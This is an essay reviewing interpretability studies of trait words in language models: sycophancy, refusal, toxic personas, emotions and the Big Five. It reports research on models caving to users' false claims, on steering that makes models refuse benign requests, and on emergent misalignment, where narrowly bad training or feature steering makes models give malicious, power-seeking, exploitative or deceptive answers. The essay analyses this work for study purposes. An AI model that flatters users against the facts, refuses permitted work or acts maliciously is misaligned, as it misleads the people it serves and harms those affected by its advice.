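*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement differently. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim but gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion.

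Their test comes from neuropsychology, which draws conclusions about the mind from the effects of brain injuries. Suppose a patient can no longer remember words but still remembers faces. Memory for words and memory for faces may depend on different parts of the brain, or words may be harder to remember, so that any injury affects them first. A second patient who remembers words but not faces rules out the second explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation. Baez and colleagues, citing Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, treat it as the gold standard for showing that two mental processes are distinct. In a language model, the equivalent is to change each of two behaviours without changing the other.

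GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 conversation openings of each kind. In one opening, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects this. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's not correct", and the model under study replies. GPT-5 judged whether each reply gave in, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. The final datasets have 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies for each kind and each model.

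The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers of the model's activations, on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on both. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. They also computed a steering vector for each kind and measured how much it could shift the rates of both.

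| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe: on factual / on opinion | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe: on opinion / on factual | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Probe trained on both: on factual / on opinion | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Shift in factual sycophancy: factual vector / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Shift in opinion sycophancy: opinion vector / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |
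| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy are close to interchangeable. A probe for one detects the other, and either vector steers both. In Llama, a probe for factual sycophancy detects opinion sycophancy little better than chance, and the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

Llama's results still fall short of a strict double dissociation, in which each intervention would leave the other behaviour unchanged. The opinion vector comes fairly close, shifting opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. But the factual vector shifted opinion sycophancy by 19 points, almost as much as it shifted factual sycophancy (22 points). "Partly separate" would be a fairer description of the two behaviours than "distinct", at least for steering.

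The probe trained on both kinds scores 0.92 on each in Llama, but a single probe can detect both even if they have no direction in common. Suppose factual sycophancy moves an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and opinion sycophancy moves it to (0, 1). A probe along either direction misses the other kind completely, but a probe along (1, 1) gives both kinds a score of 1 and a non-sycophantic reply 0. Such a probe is useful for monitoring Llama for sycophancy, but its score does not settle whether the model has one trait or two.

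Baez and colleagues also tried using the division to reduce sycophancy in Llama. Steering with one vector computed from both kinds reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Stronger steering made more than 10% of replies impossible to classify either way, which they took as a sign of damage. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. The gain on opinions is worth having, but two adjustable strengths allow many more settings, so the best result will tend to look better partly by luck. The researchers ran this comparison only in Llama. Running it in Gemma would have been informative, since two vectors should add very little there.

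The two models could also differ in how they phrase their replies. As a control, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier that looked only at the words in a reply. For Gemma, it scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. Gemma tends to give in with set phrases, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" in reply to the objection about the Nile and "You're right to push back" in reply to one about museums. A probe that detected these phrases would transfer well between facts and opinions, whatever else the model represented. For Llama, the word classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so its probes picked up somewhat more than wording. Training the word classifier on one kind of sycophancy and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer comes from phrasing.

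Steering is better evidence here, but the vectors came from the same replies, so they could include a tendency to use the set phrases.

### What the difference between models means

If both results hold, we can't say whether "sycophancy" names one thing in language models generally. The Gemma result supports using one word for giving in on facts and on opinions, while the Llama result supports dividing it. Behaviour alone would not have shown in which model the two kinds share a direction. Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations that GPT-5 could classify and only 26% of the opinion ones, yet the two kinds share a direction in Gemma. Llama's rates were closer together, at 34% and 44%.

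Two models are too few to explain the difference, especially since they come from different companies and differ in size and training. The Llama result is also specific to these datasets, in which factual and opinion conversations differ in subject matter too. In both models, a probe could tell factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly, even when the model had not been sycophantic (AUC of at least 0.99). Separating the two kinds of conversation is therefore not evidence that they involve two kinds of sycophancy. The transfer tests are more demanding because a probe that separates sycophantic from other replies in one kind of conversation has to do the same in the other.

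The format of the examples also matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) computes sycophancy directions from two non-overlapping sets of test items in the same format, in which a user describes themselves and gives an opinion. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.89 and 0.96 in every model version tested. New items in the same format therefore give nearly the same direction, so the −0.11 in Llama is unlikely to be sampling noise. It could still reflect a difference in format or content between the two datasets compared in Llama.

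The researchers in both main studies also chose the divisions in advance. This kind of test can fail, as it largely did in Gemma, so a positive result is evidence for the division. But the test can't reveal a division nobody thought of, and it gives no reason to stop at two or three parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and list emotional validation, mimicry and acceptance of the user's framing among the behaviours they left out.

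### Other places to divide it

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic agreement divides according to how the user applies pressure. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. When a user names a wrong answer ("I believe the answer is B"), a small group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B carries that opinion forward from around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. Eight of the top ten heads were the same for questions without lettered options.

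When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the right answer and promoted another. Chen and colleagues report consistent mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, though the opinion signal is spread over more heads in those models. Sycophantic agreement, a single category in the grid, may therefore have at least two mechanisms. This also makes the two main studies harder to compare. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly had users name an answer. In the conversations of Baez and colleagues, the user makes a claim at the start and later objects without repeating it, which falls somewhere between naming an answer and only asking "Are you sure?"

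Jain and colleagues divided sycophancy by something like motive. They gave Gemma-2 948 situations involving social pressure, with instructions to play a character who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14, a probe distinguished the three motives perfectly, while a classifier given only the answers was right 57.8% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy is expected, because the instructions differ and the activations reflect them, so the researchers repeated the test with the situations alone and no character. A probe still reached 96.7%.

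Their other results support treating sycophancy as a single trait. The three modes share a large direction and differ only in smaller ones. Removing a mode's own directions while the model was playing that character changed the output less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer would. The modes also use mostly the same attention heads. On this evidence, a model can represent three kinds of sycophancy distinctly and still produce them in much the same way.

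Some agreement that researchers count as sycophantic might not be. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that a user's opinion is evidence, so a reasonable model should sometimes move towards it. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. They count as sycophancy only the extra movement when the opinion comes from the user rather than the third party. The knowledge filter of Vennemeyer and colleagues handles this problem fairly well for 18 − 12, where nobody's opinion should matter, but no such filter is available for opinions about museums.

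### Features for flattery

None of these directions came from dictionary learning, but dictionaries also contain features for flattery. Templeton et al. (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their features include ones for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and empathetic agreement ("yeah, me too"). The United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* reports that setting the sycophantic-praise feature to five times its normal level gave an exaggerated response. This fits a split between praise and agreement, but a praise feature alone is weak evidence for one. A researcher would also have to show that steering with it leaves agreement unchanged.

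Other papers use features without examining how many parts "sycophancy" has. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects sycophancy features in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models by their written descriptions and tracks their strength as a model reasons. Selecting features by description assumes the trait word from the start, much as using labelled examples does. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains a probe on dictionary features. The probe classified 93 to 100% of examples correctly, compared with 100% for a probe on raw activations. The dictionary evidently keeps most of the information, but a probe can combine any number of features, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether there is a single feature for sycophancy.

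The best dictionary evidence that the behaviors called sycophancy have something in common comes from a feature that isn't about flattery. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for features that are active when a model is addressing someone. They found one by comparing instructions such as "Respond to what the user says" with instructions to continue a text, and choosing the feature whose average strength differed most. Steering the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with this feature made it abandon correct answers 85% of the time, up from 75%. On posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, steering raised validation of the writer from 50% to 81%, indirect advice from 83% to 91%, and acceptance of the writer's framing from 24% to 37%. All four measures also rose in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Baez and colleagues found the sharper division.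 Steering had no such effect in the versions without chat training.

Such a feature is presumably active in most conversations, including ones where the model politely disagrees, so it would be a poor detector of sycophancy. But it could be a common cause of several kinds of sycophancy. These can increase together because they all depend on the model treating its output as a reply to someone, even if they have separate directions later on. Sun and colleagues tested how general this dependence is by training a base model on conversations in which the other speaker was always called "John". The model was about as sycophantic towards people whose names were not in that training data.

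## Refusal, toxic characters, emotions and the Big Five

Researchers have tested directly whether "sycophancy" covers one thing or several. For other trait words, they have mostly studied other questions, such as how to steer a model's personality or why bad training data makes a model malicious. Their results still show how well the everyday words fit, which varies a good deal from case to case.

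### Refusal

People treat a model's readiness to refuse as part of its character when they call it cautious or preachy. But models may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because it calls for something they can't do, or because it leaves out information they need. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether all these refusals look alike inside a model.

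The researchers gathered 11 kinds of prompt from existing test sets. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Two ask for more than the model can do, including prompts that treat it as a person with a body. Two are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and one consists of harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 such prompts and 32 benign ones, using an activation at or near the end of the prompt, before the model answers.

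In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing abilities or missing information. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

Similarities of about 0.5 are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions draw on the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the mean activations are (1, 0, 0) for hate speech, (0, 1, 0) for incomplete requests and (0, 0, 1) for benign prompts, so that the three don't overlap. Subtracting the benign mean gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.5. A similarity of this size can therefore arise without any shared mechanism for refusing. It doesn't show separate mechanisms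 either, because the directions also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, including their topics.

The researchers also steered the model by adding each direction while it answered 200 prompts, 100 that it should refuse and 100 benign ones. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows the percentages refused after steering.

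| Model | Ten directions, prompts it should refuse | Ten directions, benign prompts | "Incomplete request" direction, should refuse / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–100 | 93–100 | 92 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88–100 | 85–100 | 65 / 70 |
| Qwen-7B | 93–97 | 90–100 | 50 / 47 |

Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions makes it refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single, shared control knob. But refusal rates this close to 100% can hide large differences between directions. If one direction were three times as effective as another, both could still reach the ceiling at these steering strengths. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the directions either, because a model that refuses all 200 prompts handles 100 of them correctly, the same number as before steering.

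The results at lower strengths are better evidence. The four directions for missing abilities and missing information raised refusal slightly more gradually than the safety directions, but with each direction, refusals of bad and benign requests rose together. That supports a common control, at least broadly.

The direction for incomplete requests is an exception. It had almost no effect on Qwen and a fairly weak one on Llama. The reported results use the same strength for every direction within each model, so a greater strength might have worked for this one. In these results, the common control is clearest in Gemma.

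The directions also differed in the kind of refusal they produced, which a count of refusals doesn't show. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person led the model to stress that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from two of the safety test sets produced talk of harm and illegality.

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also measured how much more often each dictionary feature was active on prompts the model had rightly refused than on benign prompts it had answered. They took the top ten features for each kind of refusal. A small group of features recurred across the kinds, while a larger group appeared in only one or a few, including features for replies like "I don't understand" and for legal disclaimers.

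Steering Gemma with the average of the ten feature directions had much the same effect as before, though it was weaker for unsupported requests, where the model refused 71% of the prompts it should refuse and 65% of the benign ones. Llama's results are harder to explain by a single general readiness to refuse, which should hardly make a model refuse harmless requests much more often than bad ones. For ten of the 11 kinds, the steered model refused benign prompts more often than the ones it should refuse. With the features for help with crime, it refused 98% of benign prompts and only 59% of the others.

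The names of the core features are also uncertain. The describing model described several of them in terms of harm when it worked from one test set and in terms of missing abilities when it worked from another. These features may merge the two, or the descriptions may just reflect the examples the model was given.

On balance, "refusal" splits into several features but keeps a shared core. Each core feature covers several kinds of refusal, while the features in the tail are specific to a style or topic. The core could be larger than it looks, because absorption can hide a general feature inside specific ones.

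### The toxic persona

The most effective feature for malice seems to represent a kind of character. Researchers found it while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

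An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This definition is fairly close to the everyday meaning of "malicious", though it also covers reckless advice given without ill will.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

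Wang and colleagues named the strongest of the ten, feature 10, "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds strongly to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. They interpret it as "a simulated character with consistent traits".

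If so, the feature merges several trait words. A stock villain is malicious, crude and contemptuous of rules, and one feature could make all three traits more likely. This would also explain why the misalignment spreads. Someone who gives harmful advice in a story tends to be a bad character in other ways too. A model that has learned this from its training text could produce more bad advice by playing such a character, which would also change its answers on other subjects. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, similarly describe emergent misalignment as a push into a broadly coherent "evil" persona.

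But malicious answers do not all come from feature 10. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or similar styles, such as scathing reviews, understatement and mock advice on what not to do. People wouldn't usually call a scathing film review malicious, but steering with the feature that is active on such reviews produces misaligned answers. So this feature covers some text that the word "malicious" doesn't, and only part of the text that it does.

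The features also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. "Malicious" and these features therefore cross-cut, even though feature 10 alone looks like a merge.

Feature 10 is still a good warning sign of misalignment, even though it doesn't match a word exactly. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

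It is unclear how far we should trust the word "persona", because the researchers named the feature mainly from the texts on which it is strongest, and it could also be weakly active on many others. A feature for menacing language would respond to many of the same quotations. However, the feature also responds to instructions to adopt a role, and steering with it changed what the model recommended as well as its tone. A different model, o3-mini, provides some further evidence. After the researchers rewarded it for bad advice, in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

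In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. The models trained on harmful advice had misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. The researchers then picked about 30 of the features that had changed most in each model, choosing those whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment, such as manipulation, sarcasm or an "uncensored" role.

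About 20% of the chosen features produced misaligned answers when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, one of them raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from harmful training. Vetter and colleagues call this feature "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" and consider it similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, sometimes with a note that they were hypothetical.

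Three features in Gemma 2 9B each raised misalignment above 30%, with no single dominant villain among them. On the same prompt, one produced dreams of being worshipped by the whole world, another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave, and the third produced calls for mass mobilization. Most of the effective features across the four models involve seeking power and control and treating ethics as an obstacle. That gives "malicious" some unity, but less than a single character would have.

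The difference between the two Gemmas may come partly from the dictionaries, since the one for Gemma 3 is twice as large and the researchers steered at different layers. Choosing features by their descriptions could also have missed effective ones, but it did much better than random selection. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues report the comparison, the chosen features reached average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, against 0.06% to 0.20% for features picked at random from the same high-ranking group.

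Overall, the features that were best at producing misalignment were not reliably the best at reducing it. This counts against taking any one feature as the cause of the malice, because turning down a feature that had caused a model's bad behaviour after training should help. A feature that can make a model malicious may therefore not be what made a particular model malicious. Turning down the megalomaniac feature in Gemma 2 did help, however, bringing misalignment to about 1%.

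### Emotions

Emotion words usually describe passing states rather than lasting tendencies, but they belong to the same folk psychology as trait words, and many, such as "anxious", can describe either. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They did not use dictionary learning. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per word and about 205,000 altogether. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which time the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is then

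v_e = (mean activation over stories about emotion e) − (mean activation over all the emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed the main ways in which activations vary across emotionally neutral texts. This method produces one vector per word by design, so having 171 vectors is not evidence that the model has 171 emotion concepts. Such evidence has to come from testing the vectors on other texts.

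The emotion vectors do respond to the right content. The vector for "afraid" is active on frightening passages in documents unrelated to the stories. The vectors can also activate without emotional vocabulary. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller. At a life-threatening dose, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers, even though the user said they felt great.

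The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on them (r = 0.71) and lower when the "hostile" vector was (r = −0.74).

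To test causation, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with a vector while it read half the activities, but not the other half. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they used, the effect of steering correlated closely with how well the vector had predicted preferences (r = 0.85).

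This is good evidence that the vectors matter, but weaker evidence for 35 separate emotions. Suppose the model's choices depended only on how pleasant an activity seemed. Each emotion vector contains some amount of pleasantness, positive for "blissful" and negative for "hostile". That amount would determine both how well the vector predicts preferences and how steering with it changes them, so the two would be correlated even if nothing else in the vectors mattered. The researchers also picked the 35 emotions to range from strongly negative to strongly positive, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

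Pleasantness seems to explain much of the variation among the 171 emotion vectors, though far from all of it. The direction along which they vary most accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next accounts for 15% and mostly separates calm emotions from intense ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions along the first direction correlate with people's ratings of pleasantness (0.81), and positions along the second correlate with their ratings of intensity (0.66). Similar words, such as "fear" and "anxiety", have similar vectors, and the researchers sorted all 171 into ten recognizable groups.

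Together the two directions leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so the words don't reduce to pleasantness and intensity. But near-synonyms overlap so much that a smaller vocabulary would lose little. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry surprising, and expect that a simple analysis of the emotion words themselves might give a similar result.

The emotion words match concepts that the model uses fairly well, though some near-synonyms merge. They fit less well as descriptions of the state of the model, or of the assistant it plays.

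The emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current words, whoever it belongs to. By contrast, when someone says that a friend is angry, they normally mean that the anger belongs to the friend and lasts for a while, even if the conversation changes subject. In eight test conversations where the user's feelings differed from those one would expect in the reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before the answer (r = 0.11). If a text mentions two people with different emotions and later refers back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again and the other stays low.

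The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion continuously, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues of this kind. On new dialogues of the same types, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it was barely active on ordinary documents, and even the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that any lasting emotional state is either represented in a more complicated way or recalled from earlier text when the model needs it.

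So the "afraid" vector does not reliably indicate whether the assistant is afraid. It can be active because the user is in danger, and inactive while a frightened character is discussing something else.

The model could still have lasting emotional tendencies. In all eight conversations, the "loving" vector was more active just before the assistant's answer than at the end of the user's message, even when the user had called the last response useless. A state that reliably returns whenever the assistant speaks could support a trait word such as "caring", even if it is inactive in between. But eight conversations are very few, and activity in the vector doesn't imply that the model feels anything, as the researchers stress.

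### The Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These came out of factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many ratings. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) analyzed the probabilities that a language model gave to trait adjectives. The five main components explained 74.3% of the variance in those probabilities, and each corresponded to a different Big Five trait.

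This match is very close, but it concerns how the model uses adjectives. A model that has learned from human writing that energetic people are seldom called "bashful" will reproduce that pattern regardless of how it behaves itself. To find out how the traits relate to features, we have to examine the model's internals.

In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, Courtis and Hu (2026) count the features for each trait in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They had the model write 12,000 social-media updates with varying levels of each trait, and identified which of 32,768 dictionary features differed most between high and low levels. Then they searched for the combination of features and strengths that changed the personality of the text most without hurting the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

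The best setting for extraversion raised 9 features and lowered 4. The best setting for conscientiousness raised 18 and lowered 21, and the best for openness raised 25. Courtis and Hu suggest that extraversion may have a compact representation and openness a more distributed one, which would match psychologists' view that openness has more varied facets.

The counts don't support much of this. They measure how many features worked best for steering, not how many represent the trait. The initial search also tried no more than 25 features, the number it gave for openness. Courtis and Hu had the least success with that trait. For conscientiousness, language models acting as judges identified the steered text in 94% of trials, and human judges did so in 98%. For openness, the figures were 50% and 30%. Lowering openness made the text more similar to the reference examples of an open personality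 than raising it did. The search may have kept adding features because none of them had much to do with openness.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, studied the same language model and needed only one feature per trait. They used a different family of dictionaries, which covers every layer. They wrote pairs of sentences that describe opposite behaviour in the same situation, such as an outgoing and a reserved reaction, and looked for features that were active much more often for one side of the pairs. They steered with these candidates and kept those whose effect grew steadily with steering strength.

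In most cases, the one feature chosen for each trait moved the model's answers to a personality questionnaire up or down, depending on the sign. It also changed the model's performance on a test of social skills, broadly as research on people would suggest. With more extraversion, the model became better at teamwork and self-expression and worse at managing details. More openness improved its creativity but hurt its performance on tasks that require responsibility. A feature that affected only the vocabulary of extraversion would be unlikely to have such effects, although a model that knows the stereotype of an extravert might play the part consistently.

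Neither study can settle whether conscientiousness has one feature or 39, because feature counts depend on the dictionary and on how researchers select from it. Zhang, Wang and Su picked one representative feature for each trait and did not claim that it was the only one. A single feature can steer well even if dozens of others also contribute.

None of these studies tested whether the traits share features. Courtis and Hu raise the question but leave it for later work. They expect some sharing, partly because their dictionary doesn't separate meanings completely.

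The nearest evidence concerns directions in a model's activations. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-question personality test as each of 406 fictional characters. They gave the model the resulting self-descriptions, recorded its activations as it answered unrelated questions, and used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions for different traits overlapped little. They also separated adjectives that go with a high score on a trait from those that go with a low one, although the researchers had not fitted them to adjectives.

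The Big Five traits could share features even though their five words seem to match five fairly independent directions. For example, one feature might become stronger with both extraversion and openness, while another becomes stronger with extraversion and weaker with openness. In terms of these two features, the directions for extraversion and openness would be (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, even though both traits involve both features.

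Frising and Balcells also found signs of structure shared across traits. The directions along which activations vary most, found without fitting to the scores, tended to align between traits. These directions seemed to carry no information about how strongly a character had the trait, so the shared structure may have little to do with personality. The researchers leave open whether the model represents personality as several independent factors or as one shared structure with small deviations.

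Their steering results were also mixed. Adding the extraversion direction changed which statements the model picked from a list of ten as describing itself. It had little effect on longer, open-ended answers, or when the prompt gave other information about the character. The Big Five are therefore a good match for directions that predict questionnaire scores but a weaker match for whatever controls the model's ordinary writing. In dictionary terms, they are probably splits, with an unknown amount of sharing.

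### Features named after traits

Most of these studies started from human words, an approach that is likely to find something for each word. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which would also produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, though a language model presumably has neither. Finding a direction for a word shows that the model can represent the word's meaning, but showing that the word describes the model requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

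*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) provides a rare comparison of two ways to find features for the same traits. Berg and Lulla studied the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) in Llama 3.3 70B. One set of features came from searching feature descriptions for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic". The other came from contrasting the model's answers to 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative character with its answers as a kind one. The two methods' top three features did not overlap.

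Both sets of features raised the model's Dark Triad score on a self-description questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The score went from 2.56 to 2.96 with the features from the word search and to 3.31 with those from the contrast. But only the contrast features made the model's choices in 12 invented situations more antisocial, raising the average from 1.38 to 2.15 on a similar scale, compared with 1.33 for the word-search features. The feature called "Narcissistic" may detect talk about narcissism well and have nothing to do with acting like a narcissist. Berg and Lulla ran only five trials per condition, so this deserves a larger test.

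The contrast features don't correspond to the three traits either. They are described as "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". The manipulation feature increased exploitation of others but not aggression or callousness, while the "acting without consequences" feature increased both. The "disregard" feature mostly made the model more emphatic about harmful choices it already endorsed. The features seem to cut across the traits, though the contrast used all three traits at once and could hardly have separated them.

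The researchers report that the features raise the antisocial score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 separately, which adds up to 0.85, and by 0.77 when combined. These figures contradict their claim that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones.

Their main claim is that the steered model exploits people more but doesn't deceive them more. Under steering, two situations that tested deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at the lowest score of 1. Those scores could have risen, because when the researchers told the model to be Machiavellian, the average over all 12 situations reached 4.83, which would be impossible if those two had stayed at 1. So steering seems not to have affected these forms of deception. A separate game in which the model could lie for gain is weaker evidence, because the model answered the same way under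 every condition, including the Machiavellian instruction.

The claim depends, however, on what counts as deception. Steering made the model more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it stood to benefit, with the score rising from 2.0 to 3.6. Berg and Lulla classified this behaviour as exploitation. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted infection from a partner. Many people would call both of these deceptive. The features may separate some kinds of antisocial behaviour from others, but they don't seem to separate exploitation from deception.

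## The argument for eliminating trait words

Berg and Lulla's features do not line up with "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian", but this mismatch does not settle what to do with the words. The most radical proposal, elimination, comes from eliminative materialists, philosophers of mind who argued in the 1980s that "belief" and "desire" may not refer to anything. They wrote about people, and more about beliefs than traits, but a case for eliminating trait words for language models needs much the same steps and faces many of the same objections.

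### Folk psychology as a failing theory

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that folk psychology is a theory. People explain one another's behaviour with rough laws, for example that people do what they believe will get them what they want, unless another desire interferes. Words such as "belief" get their meaning from these laws. Theories can be false, and Churchland thinks this one may be so badly false that people will abandon the word "belief", as chemists abandoned "phlogiston", their name for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

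Churchland's evidence is that folk psychology explains little and isn't improving. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn, and people today use it to explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. It also doesn't connect with biology and neuroscience, which increasingly fit together with the rest of science. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. Lycan, another philosopher of mind, notes that nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification, and that even its best-known supporters treated it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

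According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, critics replied that a theory can be incomplete without being false, and that folk psychology has inspired plenty of productive research. The charge of stagnation also doesn't fit trait words for language models well, since researchers have already redefined "sycophancy" more than once.

According to Churchland's history of folk psychology, people once spoke literally of the wind's anger and the moon's jealousy, and only gradually restricted such talk to humans and other higher animals. Calling a chatbot malicious extends such talk again, and may repeat an old mistake. But unlike the wind, language models learn from human writing, which is full of malicious characters, so they have a way to acquire something like human traits.

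Among Churchland's examples, alchemy is the most relevant to features. Some alchemists explained the behaviour of materials by four spirits, one of which, mercury, supposedly made metals shiny and easy to melt. Chemists later sorted materials by their elements, and the old categories cut across the new ones so badly that one theory could not be reduced to the other. Churchland thinks alchemy deserved to be eliminated completely.

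Churchland then imagines a last defender of alchemy, who says that having the spirit of mercury just means tending to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other things that do the same. No discovery about elements could refute that. Churchland calls this move a smokescreen, because it could equally be used to defend phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine. His target was functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief is its causal role, whatever it consists of. Anyone who defends the word "sycophantic" by saying it names only a pattern of behaviour is making a similar move.

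The move isn't always empty, however. A category defined by dispositions is useful if things that share some of them tend to share others, including ones nobody has checked yet. Philosophers call such a category projectible, meaning that its examined members are a good guide to its unexamined ones. "Shiny and easy to melt" is a poor category in this respect, since it covers both tin and ice. Experiments can test whether "sycophantic" is any better.

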